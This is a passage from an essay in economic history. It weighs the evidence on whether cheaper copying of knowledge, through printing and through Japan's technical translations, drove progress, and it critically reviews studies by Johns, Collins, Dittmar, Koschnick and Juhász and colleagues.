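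The historian Adrian Johns argued against fixity in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), which is mainly about early modern London. Buyers there could not assume that a printed book contained what its author had written, or that the author had agreed to its publication. Printers reissued each other's books without permission and sometimes put false names on them. They also corrected pages while the press was running and bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so two copies of the same edition could differ. This undermines Eisenstein's example of the list of errata, which depends on copies having the same errors.

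In Johns's view, readers came to trust print because people worked hard to make it trustworthy. The Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, kept a register of who had the right to print which title. According to *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, publishers had long been putting their names on title pages to discourage piracy. The Royal Society, the London scientific body founded in 1660, appointed its own printers and kept a register of members' discoveries to settle disputes over who had made them first.

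Printing could also spread measurements that the person who made them had rejected. John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal, spent decades measuring the positions of stars and refused to publish before he was satisfied. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley had his catalogue printed against his wishes. Flamsteed thought the edition was full of errors, so he got hold of about 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents. His own version appeared in 1725, after his death.

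The American Historical Review published an exchange between Eisenstein and Johns in 2002. Eisenstein restated her case that the change from scribes to printers had been a revolution that historians were slow to acknowledge. Johns objected to treating reliability as an automatic result of the press, though he did not deny that printing had enormous consequences. He also argued that the idea of a "printing revolution" was created around the time of the French Revolution, when writers like Condorcet made the press the turning point in their story of progress.

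Eisenstein and Johns were partly answering different questions. Eisenstein asked what changed when printers replaced scribes, while most of Johns's evidence comes from a time when print was already a century or two old. A pirated edition full of mistakes may still be better than a manuscript at the end of a long line of copies. Johns has the stronger argument on timing. If guild rules, learned societies and reputations took two hundred years to make print dependable, then the press lowered transmission cost long before it lowered access cost by as much. Some of what Eisenstein credits to printing would then be due to the people who built those institutions. But the institutions grew up around print, and most of them would probably have had little purpose without it.

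### What this view predicts

If transmission mostly follows progress, demand for texts should rise before the cost of copying them falls, as demand for manuscripts did in the 1400s. Cities that got presses should already have been growing faster than others, or have had more schools, monasteries and trade. After researchers adjust for those differences, the printing cities' lead in growth should shrink towards zero. A city that got a press early because it happened to be near Mainz should do no better than a similar city farther away.

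Cheaper copying should also have little effect where people have few reasons to use it, as in the eighteenth-century Ottoman Empire, where printers issued very few books. Where people do use it, they should mostly buy more of what they were already buying. Discovery should depend on how many people are paid to look for new things and on what employers will do with the results. If that funding runs out while books stay cheap, discovery should slow.

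Hugh-Jones and Tvede's version predicts that places where printers sold a lot of moral advice became more productive first and bought technical books later. Testing this would require comparing counts of books by subject and town with wages. If technical books came first and wages followed, that would count against their theory and favor Condorcet's.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics would come from natural experiments, such as a law or a war that opened or closed access to a store of knowledge. If inventors then produced more when they gained access or less when they lost it, transmission would have to be causing some of the progress.

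## The view that it pays only where people can use what they receive

A third view is that cheap transmission can cause progress, but only under certain conditions. Recipients need enough skill to understand what they receive, the content has to be something that people can write down, and someone nearby has to show them whatever the writing leaves out. Economists and historians who hold this view expect a large effect in some places and almost none in others.

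Someone who already bakes wheat bread needs only a written recipe to make rye, but someone who has never baked may need weeks beside an experienced baker. Suppose, for illustration, that learning a trade costs one month's wages for a manual and 24 months' wages for practice under an expert. Making the manual free cuts the total by 4 percent, from 25 months' wages to 24. If no expert lives within reach, the free manual may change nothing. Long training was normal for apprentices, who usually served three or four years in continental Europe. An English law of 1562 required seven, though the courts rarely enforced it.

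### What a manual leaves out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge." In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how they do it.

An earlier example from Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) explains why a better description would not always help. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle curves to the right, which pushes the rider upright and usually a little too far, so the rider makes the same correction to the left. Polanyi's rule is that, for a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so someone riding twice as fast needs a turn only a quarter as sharp. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule.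 A beginner who memorized it would still fall off, because nobody can do the calculation in the time available.

Even trained physicists can struggle to build a device from published papers, as the sociologist Harry Collins showed in *The TEA Set* (1974). After a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, other laboratories tried to build their own. They had the published papers and plenty of trained staff, but Collins found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in touch with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or a move of staff. Talking to a go-between who had never built one did not help, and even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

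Collins later described a detail that could be left out of written accounts. The wire between a large capacitor and one of the laser's electrodes had to be very short. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins the two parts but not how long it is. Physicists who copied the layout of a working machine could get the length right without knowing that it mattered, so they would have had no reason to mention it in a paper.

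This was a small study of one device, and Collins also found an obstacle besides tacit knowledge: some scientists held back information from rivals, answering questions truthfully but volunteering little. One person can end a secret by publishing it, and cheaper copying then spreads it widely, but cheaper copying can do much less for a skill that nobody knows how to describe.

It is hard to tell whether printers could not write down how to cast type or chose not to. The craft spread with workers from Mainz long before Biringuccio published his blueprint. This seems to support the third view, since printers had the best means of copying knowledge and still passed on their own craft in person. But they had an obvious reason to leave the method out of their books, and Biringuccio's blueprint suggests that much of it could be put on paper. The ninety-year delay is therefore good evidence that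 skilled workers were needed to spread the craft, but much weaker evidence that writing could not have spread it.

### Skill that travelled with people

If people learn a craft mainly by watching someone do it, how fast it spreads depends on who can learn from whom. In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018) use this idea to help explain why Western Europe pulled ahead of other regions before the Industrial Revolution. Between 1500 and 1700, European craftsmen made large advances in shipbuilding, clockmaking, lens grinding and many other trades. According to the paper, few of these advances had much to do with formal written knowledge, and printed material played only a limited part in training craftsmen.

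Apprentices started with deliveries, cleaning and guarding the shop. Masters explained little, so the boys learned mostly by watching and copying, which one historian calls "stealing with their eyes". Parents often paid the master at the start but could not check whether he was teaching their son properly, and the master might spend a year training a boy who then ran away. Unless someone could punish cheating, parents would do best to teach their sons themselves, and each family's methods would stay in the family. An extended family, or clan, can enforce apprenticeship agreements among its members through reputation, while guilds and courts can enforce them between strangers.

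In the model that de la Croix and colleagues build on this history, a young craftsman who learns from several older ones adopts the best technique he has seen. A simple example shows why strangers matter. Rank the techniques of all the masters in a region from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. An apprentice who learns from one master chosen at random ends up, on average, at 50. The best of *m* masters chosen at random has an average rank of

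100 × *m* / (*m* + 1),

which is 75 for three masters and 90 for nine. But if the three masters are uncles who all learned from the same grandfather, they know nearly the same things. The apprentice then stays close to 50 however many of them he visits. In the model, techniques therefore improve slowly where only parents teach, faster within clans, and faster again where guilds or courts let unrelated people train each other.

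The historical record fits this view in some respects. In seventeenth-century London, relatives trained between 7 and 28 percent of apprentices. In China, young men usually learned from members of their own lineage, and even the guilds followed clan lines. After their training, European craftsmen often travelled as journeymen, working in one town after another, where they learned local methods and showed their own to apprentices. Nuremberg's metalworkers and Venice's glassmakers tried to prevent this by having their apprentices swear not to practise the trade anywhere else, with little success. Rulers who wanted an industry of their own recruited foreign masters.

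All this concerns the diffusion of existing techniques. The paper's model allows for some new inventions, but most of its growth comes from the young learning better techniques from older workers. In the example above, learning from more masters can bring everyone closer to 100, but somebody has to invent a better technique before anyone can go past 100.

The comparison with China is the weak point of the argument. Europe and China differed in much besides apprenticeship, including their politics, wars and patterns of trade, and a model can show only that apprenticeship could have produced a gap in technique. Growth could also have encouraged apprenticeship, because growing towns attract strangers who need training. The role of guilds is especially doubtful, since many restricted entry and some opposed new methods. Dutch guilds normally left apprenticeship contracts alone, and by the 1600s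 contracts could work without guilds. The evidence that travelling workers spread techniques is much stronger than the evidence that guilds were responsible.

### Readers who could use science

More scientific knowledge than craft knowledge can be written down, but readers still have to understand it. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2015) identifies such readers in eighteenth-century France by counting subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, which included plates of workshop tools and methods. The counts come from a cheaper edition of the late 1770s, which sold about 8,000 sets, most of them in France. The paper compares the number of subscribers per person in each city with how fast the city grew.

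Cities with more subscribers to the Encyclopédie per head grew faster after France began to industrialize around 1750, but not before. Places where more people could read were better off, but they did not grow faster. Squicciarini and Voigtländer also matched British patents to a survey of French firms from the 1840s. Firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive in the industries where technology had advanced most. So the ability to read was apparently not enough, and a small group with a serious interest in science and technology made a difference.

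This is mainly evidence about diffusion, because French firms were largely adopting techniques that already existed elsewhere. It is also more about readers than about cheap transmission, since the sets were expensive and people chose to subscribe. A high count may therefore mark a city whose residents were rich and ambitious, and which would have prospered without the sets. The lack of any difference before 1750 makes this less likely, but a city's prospects could still have improved later for some other reason. Many known subscribers were nobles, clergymen, lawyers and officials, who did not run factories. They may have invested in firms or encouraged those who did, but we can't tell from the counts how what they read came to be used in workshops.

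Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, comes closer to measuring innovation. He tests Mokyr's claim that science and craft began to improve each other in the eighteenth century, using nearly 286,000 titles published in England or in English between 1600 and 1800, plus short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. Title pages then averaged about 55 words, so they read like brief summaries. About 11,000 of the texts belong to the two groups he compares, science (such as physics and astronomy) and craft (such as navigation and the trades).

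He first trained a language model on historical titles so that a computer could score how close two texts are in meaning. A text then counts as innovative if later work in its field resembles it more than earlier work did:

innovation = similarity to later titles / similarity to earlier titles.

In both halves Koschnick uses only the 20 closest titles, and the later ones come from the next 20 years. He measures spillover, the influence of one kind of knowledge on the other, in a similar way. For example, a 1765 book on waterwheels scores high if it is closer to recent physics than earlier books on similar subjects were. He then asks whether texts with more spillover were also more innovative than others in the same field and period.

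Before 1720, craft texts that borrowed more from science were less innovative. The relationship turned positive in 1740–1759 and was a little stronger in 1760–1779, when the estimated coefficient was 0.146. Both measures are in logarithms, so doubling the spillover multiplies innovation by

2^0.146 ≈ 1.106,

a rise of 10.6 percent. In the other direction, doubling the spillover from craft to science went with an 8.3 percent rise in innovation. For patents alone, the link with science appeared only in 1760–1779.

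The early negative result may have arisen because some theories were wrong and some workable ideas cost too much. The belief that nature abhors a vacuum, for example, suggested that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but in practice it fails above about ten metres. Melting metal with a burning glass worked but was too expensive. Waterwheels show how the relationship could improve even while the theory was still poor. Eighteenth-century theorists made wrong predictions about the efficiency of different wheels, but engineers such as John Smeaton tested working models, changing one thing at a time and measuring the result. Traditional wheels turned about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy into useful work, and improved designs reached 60 to 80 percent.

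Some craft writers drew more on science than others. Between 1740 and 1779, craft texts by fellows of the Royal Society scored about 9 percent higher on spillovers from science, and those by members of the Society of Arts, a London body that promoted useful knowledge, about 13 percent higher. Borrowing from science was also associated with more innovation in craft texts whose wording was closer to the language of precise measurement. Writers who called themselves engineers showed no advantage in those decades, which counts against the view that practical skill was the main requirement.

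The two trends might only reflect a change in how people wrote. To check this, Koschnick repeated the exercise with influence from dozens of other subjects, including poetry, law and travel, and none showed as strong a link in 1760–1779. He also had a modern language model rewrite the titles in plain style, with similar results. But the measures are rough. For patents between 1720 and 1799, the raw correlation between a patent's innovation score and later references to it is only 0.02. A text can also score high because it started a fashion. The link for 1760–1779 loses statistical significance when he adds patents to the sources of spillovers, and he finds no significant link for textile patents, although textiles were central to the Industrial Revolution.

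Koschnick presents his results as associations, and a talented author may simply have read widely and written original books. The change in sign is still useful evidence, because presses printed scientific books throughout these two centuries, yet craft writers who drew on them in the first half of the period did not benefit. The number of copies alone can't explain the change. Better science, better-trained readers or easier access through societies and encyclopedias could, but they all changed at around the same time.

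### Japan's dictionaries and foreign teachers

Japan had to create most of these conditions within a few decades. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, treat the Japanese government's effort as a natural experiment. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages for books on industry, agriculture, commerce and applied science. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while 71 books were in Arabic.

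Before Japan opened to the West, few people there could have read a British manual. In the 1850s and 1860s an adviser named Ishikawa Masatatsu helped a regional lord set up the country's first cotton-spinning mill. The lord had an English book on the subject, but Ishikawa knew Dutch but not English, so they sent it away for translation into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him.

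Direct translation was difficult because Japanese had no words for things like the railway or the telegraph, and two translators might invent different ones. The government set up the Institute of Barbarian Books to work on the problem. It published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Translators made new words from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, such as *denshin*, "electric message", for the telegraph. A reader might not guess the meaning of such a word at first but would easily remember it.

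New words entered Japanese at about 100 a year before the first dictionary, about 500 a year after it, and more than 1,000 a year after the second. Translators produced Japanese versions of only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total had reached 608 by 1900. Private publishers had little reason to pay for this work, since a competitor could paraphrase any translation. Nearly three-quarters of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify from 1870 to 1885 worked for the government.

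Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, and then rose within 13 years to about 60 percent. To find out whether the books had anything to do with it, the three economists compared industries. They collected English-language manuals for each industry and the summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, and turned each set of texts into a list of numbers recording how often each word appeared, with less weight on words that are common everywhere. If *P* is the list for the patents and *M* the list for an industry's manuals, the industry's score is

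(*P* · *M*) / (‖*P*‖ ‖*M*‖).

The numerator multiplies the two lists word by word and adds the products, and the denominator adjusts for the size of the lists. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn had the highest score, 0.146, and lead scored 0.007. Because all the texts were in English, the score does not depend on what Japanese officials chose to translate.

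In Japan, exports and productivity grew faster in industries that had more to learn from British patents. Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry one standard deviation higher on the score, roughly the gap between a typical industry and one well above average. Productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster, though Juhász and colleagues infer productivity from patterns of trade. In the rest of the world, the same difference in score went with export growth that was about 3 points a year slower on average.

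They also report that countries speaking one of the four main technical languages followed a pattern similar to Japan's, but the similarity is limited. They estimate the relationship at −7.0 points a year in regions outside that group and 7.8 points higher within it, so those countries gained less than one point a year. Japan's gain was about fifteen times as large. The authors' explanation that a latecomer had more to learn is reasonable, but it means that most of the evidence for a large effect comes from one country.

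The timing helps their case. Between 1875 and 1880, Japanese exports grew more slowly in the high-scoring industries, as they did in other poor countries. By 1895 the relationship between an industry's score and its export growth had turned clearly positive, after the number of technical books in Japan's national library had grown from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and changed its government in 1868, so neither event fits the timing of this change well. The result also holds without textiles or exports to Asia, and after adjusting for each industry's use of steam power.

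Schooling and foreign teachers are harder to rule out as causes. Elementary school became compulsory in 1872, and by 1890 about 91 percent of boys and 72 percent of girls were enrolled. The government founded an engineering college in 1871 and hired about 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, who worked for an average of about four years each. One official buying equipment abroad had said that Japan should bring home "a live machine", meaning a foreign teacher, as well as a dead one. The first pupils from these schools reached workshops at about the same time as the translated manuals, and industries close to British technology probably needed those pupils most. Comparing industries therefore can't show how much of the gain came from books and how much from people. Cotton mills that employed a college-trained engineer in the 1890s were more productive than those without one, though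 the mills with engineers may also have had more money.

That is a problem for the claim that the books themselves were decisive, but much less of one for the third view, that each would have done little without the other. The study is about the spread of existing technology. Most of the British patents were decades old when Japanese firms caught up with them, and the results don't show whether translation helped anyone in Japan invent something new.

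### What a new technology should do, on this view

If the third view is right, a new way of passing on knowledge should help people with relevant skills first and widen the gap between them and everyone else for a time. Printing should have done more for a town with a university than for a similar town without one. A later fall in cost should bring benefits fastest for content that people can state completely, such as the prices and orders that merchants sent by telegraph. The gains should arrive late wherever schools have to train the users first, and a government that pays for copies but not for teachers should gain less than it expected.

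People who can demonstrate a technique should also become more valuable as written instructions become cheaper, because more learners will have the manual and need help with what it leaves out. If employers stopped hiring these people and learners did just as well, the manual would have to contain more of the skill than the theory implies. The same would be true if places with few trained workers gained as much from cheap copies as places with many.

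The view is hard to test because its supporters can count successes as evidence and explain almost any failure afterwards by pointing to something that was missing. Juhász and colleagues count about 1,000 technical books in China in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many translated from Russian. Yet income per head in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and conclude that written knowledge is necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient. They may well be right, but to test the view, researchers would have to measure schooling, the supply of experienced workers and the freedom to use new methods before the cost of transmission falls, and then predict where the gains will appear.

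All of these predictions are for technologies that carry words, figures and drawings. Film can show a craftsman's hands at work, and copying an AI model's weights passes on the skill itself. With these technologies, the shortage of people who can demonstrate what words and drawings leave out should matter less, but learners or firms would still need to know what to do with the skill.

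## Did printing make European cities and science grow?

Economists have tested the three views on several hundred European cities by comparing those where printers set up early with similar cities that had no press. The results best fit the view that cheaper transmission of knowledge helps only where people can use what they receive, but the largest estimates depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

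### Towns with a press and towns without

The main study is Dittmar's 2011 article, which uses population estimates at century intervals for European towns that had at least 5,000 inhabitants at some time between 1000 and 1800. He located the presses using two histories of printing and a British Library catalogue of 27,873 books printed before 1501. By 1500 printers had worked in 205 cities, but 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press, so he could compare large cities with and without one.

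He measures a city's growth as

ln(population in 1600 / population in 1500),

in units called log points. A town that grew from 10,000 to 13,000 people scores 0.26, and the average for the century was 0.27. If two towns start out the same size and one grows by 0.19 log points more, it ends up about 21 percent larger.

The simplest comparison is between 135 cities that had an early press and 319 that did not, with bigger cities given more weight. The printing cities grew by 0.27 and the others by 0.07, but this lead varied widely between countries. It was only 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy, which together had 61 of the 135 printing cities. In the Netherlands, the printing cities grew more slowly than the others. The lead was 0.95 in England, but the comparison includes only two English printing cities, one of which was London.

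Dittmar then compares cities while holding constant their size in 1500, their country, how well their region protected property from rulers, and whether they had a university, a royal capital, a seaport, a navigable river or a Roman past. In a stricter version, he uses 202 cities with population figures for every century from 1300 to 1800 and compares each city's growth with its own earlier growth. The table gives the published estimates for 1500–1600. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the article's standard errors.

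| Comparison | Cities | Lead of printing cities (log points) | 95 percent range | Extra size by 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cities | 495 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.31 | 21% |
| Same cities over time | 202 | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 40% |
| Same, ports only | 45 | 1.39 | 0.57 to 2.21 | 300% |
| Same, inland only | 157 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.39 | 11% |
| Distance from Mainz as instrument | 410 | 0.58 | 0.01 to 1.15 | 78% |

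In his abstract, Dittmar summarizes the result as growth "60% faster" than in otherwise similar cities, but no estimate in the table matches that figure exactly. It is also easy to confuse with the 60 percentage points in his VoxEU column on the earlier working paper. The column gives leads of 21, 35 and 60 points, while the published article gives 21, 40 and 78.

The printing cities' growth lead did not shrink towards zero after adjusting for their other advantages, contrary to what sceptics predicted. Dittmar explains that printers tended to choose large cities, which typically grew slowly, so adjusting for size increases the lead. He also finds that presses were no more common near paper mills or, in the German lands, near metalworking districts.

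His evidence that the printing cities had no head start is less solid. Between 1400 and 1500 they led similar cities by 0.07, which is not statistically different from zero. The range runs from −0.09 to 0.23, which rules out a very large head start but not one as big as the later lead of 0.19. There is also only one population figure per century, so we can't tell whether a city's growth picked up before or after its printer arrived, which on average was in 1476.

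### Why the gains went to ports

Nearly all of the gain was in ports. Among inland cities, the estimated advantage of having a press is small and could easily be zero. A port with a press would have ended the century about four times as large as a port that started at the same size without one. Only 16 ports in the sample had an early press, so that figure is very imprecise, but the gap between ports and inland cities is too large to ignore.

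Ports were less likely than other cities to get a press, so printers don't seem to have picked them for their prospects. Dittmar's explanation is that cheap print was especially useful to merchants. The first known printed mathematics textbook, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people going into trade. In the first Portuguese arithmetic, published in 1519, the author wrote that his country needed it for dealings with merchants in India, Persia and Ethiopia. Transport by water was cheap, so merchants in ports had more chances to use better methods of calculating profits and exchange rates.

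That is what we would expect under the third view, and it is the kind of spillover that Clark's calculation leaves out. The result gives less support to the optimistic view that printing speeds up discovery, because a merchant who learns bookkeeping from a manual is using a method that others already had.

### Could distance from Mainz matter for other reasons?

Printers might still have favoured towns with good prospects that don't appear in the statistics, so Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrument. The early printers who spread across Europe were almost all Germans, and most had trained under Gutenberg, his partners or someone they had taught. Their trade secrets included the recipe for type metal, a mixture of lead, tin and antimony. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take a press apart to keep it from the heirs. Printers who found a financial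 backer in a nearby town had little reason to travel further.

The estimate has two parts. A city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and it grew by about 0.02 log points less in the next century. In the regressions the figures are −0.06 and −0.03 for each unit of the logarithm of distance, and the effect of a press is

−0.03 / −0.06 = 0.5,

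or 0.58 before rounding. Because the method divides by 0.06, it multiplies any mistake in the top number by about 17. If distance from Mainz slowed growth by even 0.01 through some route other than printing, 0.17 of the 0.58 would have nothing to do with presses.

Trade along the Rhine could also have helped cities near Mainz grow. Mainz stands on the river, which linked the Low Countries with the roads over the Alps to Italy. Dittmar adjusts for navigable rivers, seaports, latitude and longitude, which accounts for the most basic geographic differences between cities. But a city can profit from a trade route without standing on it, and none of his controls measures that benefit directly.

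He also checked whether distance from Mainz was related to city growth before printing, when it should not have been. For 1400–1500 he found no statistically significant link, but only because the estimate was much less precise. At −0.05, it was larger in magnitude than the −0.03 for the century after. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared cities within the same country, cities far from Mainz grew faster in the 1400s, though again within the margin of error. The check therefore does not rule out that cities near Mainz were already growing faster than the rest before printing. Reassuringly, he found that they were no more likely to have had a university in 1450.

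In another test, Dittmar replaced distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg. Only distance from Mainz gave a significant effect. The other estimates were erratic, including −14.25 for Paris, which happens when distance from a city barely predicts where presses were set up and the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The test confirms that Mainz was special in spreading presses, but it doesn't show that distance from Mainz affected growth only through presses.

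The effects of the Reformation are harder to separate from those of printing, because Protestants wanted people to read the Bible and Martin Luther began his protest in 1517 in Wittenberg, about 370 kilometres from Mainz. Dittmar's estimates for distance from Mainz do not change when he adds distance from Wittenberg to the regressions. He also finds that German-speaking cities near Wittenberg were no more likely to get a new press after 1517. By then, distance from Mainz no longer made a press less likely either, which fits his account of printing as a trade secret that was becoming known.

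These checks make it unlikely that Luther's movement alone explains the result. But printing itself spread Protestantism, as Jared Rubin showed in 2014 using distance from Mainz as an instrument. If Protestant cities then grew faster for religious or political reasons, the estimated effect of printing would include that growth. Printing would still have caused it, but not by spreading useful knowledge. Printing could also have hurt cities by spreading Protestantism, since religious wars emptied many towns. Over the three centuries to 1800, Germany's printing cities grew more slowly than its other cities.

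The instrument gives a surprisingly large effect, three times that of the plain regression. Dittmar suggests that the regression understates the effect because whether a city had a press is a crude measure of how much its people read. He also considers whether cities near Mainz had more to gain, and gets an even larger estimate, 0.67, when he leaves out the Italian cities. But a hidden advantage of the region around Mainz would also produce a large estimate, so the plain regression's 0.19 is safer. It also falls within the instrument's range of 0.01 to 1.15.

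### When a printer died

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, provide a useful test that does not involve Mainz. They compiled records of what printers in European cities published between 1454 and 1600, and treated printers' deaths as chance events that changed how many firms competed in a city. Their 2017 draft, *New Media and Market Structure*, which they marked as preliminary, describes the method most fully.

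Nearly 40 percent of printing cities had a single firm and almost 20 percent had two, and firms often agreed not to compete. Dittmar found in *New media, competition and growth* that when an owner died, his firm printed much less. But the agreement not to compete often collapsed and new printers moved in, so competition in the city increased. According to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), one additional printer lowered a city's book prices by 25 percent within a decade.

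Dittmar and Seabold also sorted the books by content, picking out merchants' manuals by hand from more than 295,000 publications. These were textbooks on commercial arithmetic, bookkeeping and payment by bill of exchange, a written order that let merchants settle debts without carrying coins. Merchants in northern Italy had used such methods since the 1300s, but few people elsewhere had learned them before printing. Cities that printed more manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600, while other kinds of printing had no reliable link with growth.

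Printers' deaths provide evidence that manuals contributed to city growth. In Dittmar and Seabold's draft, the death of a printer who specialized in manuals led to more manuals and faster growth in that city, while the deaths of other printers had neither effect. They also looked at careers recorded in the *Deutsche Biographie*, the standard German biographical dictionary. When a manual printer died, the number of people in their late teens and early twenties who went on to succeed in business and the professions changed, but the number who did so in the Church or the nobility did not.

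One objection is that the epidemics that killed printers also led cities to expand public services, which eventually helped them grow, according to a report on Dittmar's research project in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. But an epidemic would have killed all kinds of printers, and it is hard to see why it would have helped a city only when the printer who died had printed arithmetic books. The bigger weakness is that manuals were scarce outside commercial cities, so the result may come from a few trading centres where growth was likely anyway.

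The draft also shows another way printing could help cities, by spreading the Reformation. German cities with more competition among printers before 1517 printed more Protestant works afterwards, and cities with more Protestant printing were more likely to pass laws that reorganized the local church. Those laws often funded schools and other public services.

### What happened to professors' pay

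In a preliminary 2019 draft, Dittmar used the payrolls of seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599 to study whether printing helped science. Each record gives one professor's salary in one year. The draft reports 8,357 salaries in its main chart but 7,015 in its regressions.

In the third quarter of the 1400s, the median professor earned slightly less than a skilled building worker. By the second quarter of the 1500s he earned twice as much. Skilled workers' premium over labourers stayed roughly the same, so the increase did not reflect a general rise in the reward for skill. Professors of scientific subjects gained most. Their average pay rose from 2.1 times a skilled worker's wage before 1475 to 3.9 times afterwards, while other professors' average pay rose from 1.8 to 2.9 times.

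Dittmar then compares science professors with other professors at the same university in the same years. The gap in pay between the two groups, which had not been growing before, was about 30 percent wider in 1475–1499 than in 1450–1474 and stayed wider for most of the 1500s. Pay for humanists, who taught rhetoric, poetry and classical languages, had been rising faster than pay for others, but that trend reversed after printing arrived. Among professors who published, pay rose after a scientific book by an estimated 0.67 log points (nearly double) in Italy and 0.22 (about 25 percent) at German-speaking universities. These estimates come from a small group, since few professors published.

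Universities were teaching more science as well as paying more for it, which points to greater demand rather than a shrinking supply of science teaching. In records of 29,016 courses, the share in scientific subjects had fallen gradually before rising sharply from the late 1400s. Records of 21,586 graduates of German universities also show more of them going into scientific careers from the mid-1400s, before the Reformation. But at most about one graduate in a hundred entered such a career, and the count includes ordinary town doctors.

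Printing reached all the Italian university cities at nearly the same time, arriving in Rome in 1467, Florence and Bologna in 1471 and Padua in 1472. The salaries can therefore be used to compare science with other subjects, and the years before printing with those after, but not places with and without a press. Anything else that raised the demand for scientists in the 1470s would give the same result. Dittmar points out that the rise began before Columbus's voyage and the Reformation. The fall of Constantinople in 1453 is also a poor explanation, because most of the Greek scholars who came to Italy had arrived earlier, and most were not scientists.

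For some subjects, though, the timing fits his argument less well. Medicine counts as a science in these figures, and average pay in medicine may have started rising before 1475. Within the arts faculty, which taught astronomy, mathematics and natural philosophy, science professors' pay did not rise sharply above their colleagues' until after 1500. By then Columbus had reached the Americas, and French armies had invaded Italy, which gave rulers a reason to hire mathematicians who understood fortresses and guns. Historians have suggested both events as causes of the demand for mathematics, and the salary data can't separate their effects from a delayed effect of printing.

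The draft also covers 2,202 cities across Europe. From 1450 onwards, cities with a university became 18 percentage points more likely than others to have an active scientist in any half-century, and cities with a royal court 15 points more likely. Neither had been an advantage before. Dittmar concludes that printing made old institutions useful to science. Adding whether a city had a working printer should confirm this, but the estimated extra effect for university cities is exactly zero. He calls this unsurprising because almost every university city had a press, which left hardly anything to compare. His conclusion is plausible and fits the third view, but the timing is the only evidence for it. It also agrees with *On the Birth of Science as We Know It* (DeLong 2026), which treats networks that depended on printing as one of five causes that strengthened each other, along with divided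 elites, instrument-making crafts, a religious climate fairly open to experiment, and institutions that helped scholars settle what to believe.

### Where famous scientists were born

*How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2017) counts famous people as another way to measure science. It uses people with entries in more than 15 language editions of Wikipedia, and a second list compiled from printed encyclopedias. The number of such people born each year, relative to world population, was flat for some 1,500 years and then rose by more than half around the time printing was introduced. There was no such jump among political and religious leaders when they were counted separately.

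They then used distance from Mainz in the same way as Dittmar. Among 5,335 cities, those with a press by 1500 produced significantly more scientists and artists, but not significantly more political leaders. The estimate for scientists rises from 0.09 in the plain regression to 0.22 with the instrument. They claim that distance from Mainz "can only affect" the number of famous births through printing. This is much bolder than Dittmar's claim, because their main regressions do not adjust for any other city characteristics, including size.

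A second result suggests a problem with using distance from Mainz as an instrument. Among cities that got a press, the instrument implies that getting it one year earlier brought forward the birth of the first famous scientist by about 13 years. At that rate, a press ten years earlier would mean a scientist born 129 years earlier, in many cases well before Gutenberg was born. Distance from Mainz more likely reflects wealth, size or something else that these regressions omit.

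Fame also depends on records. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues partly accept this, concluding that new media shift the historical record towards the kinds of people those media suit. Birthplace is also a poor guide to where scientists worked. Galileo, for example, was born in Pisa but did much of his best-known work in Padua. This study therefore adds little to the evidence from professors' payrolls, which clerks kept whether or not a professor became famous.

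### From Latin to spoken languages

A press is of limited use to people who cannot read the language of its books, and about 72 percent of books printed before 1501 were in Latin. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran show in *Language, Knowledge, and Growth* that the share of titles in spoken languages rose from about 30 percent in 1500 to almost 60 percent in 1600, and that the change began straight after the Reformation. Dittmar, in a draft paper, finds a steeper rise for scientific books, from 1 percent to 60 percent.

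A shared written language such as Latin lets educated people understand each other over a large area with many dialects, but it also restricts written knowledge to an elite, as Binzel and colleagues explain in their VoxEU column, *Vernacularisation and linguistic democratisation*. When printers switched to spoken languages, cities got more books, on a wider range of subjects and by a wider range of authors. To test whether this affected growth, Binzel and colleagues use linguistic differences between cities as a source of variation in how many titles came out in the local language. They report that the switch had long-term consequences for economic development.

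Language might also affect growth in ways unrelated to printing. Merchants who speak the same language trade more easily, and the religious movement that pushed hardest for the use of spoken languages also changed laws and schools. Still, this work helps explain a puzzle in the city data. Presses were in place by 1500, but most people in those cities could not have read most of what the presses printed. Latin books became cheaper to copy in the 1450s, but ordinary merchants still had little access to the knowledge in them until someone translated them.

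### Where did the new townspeople come from?

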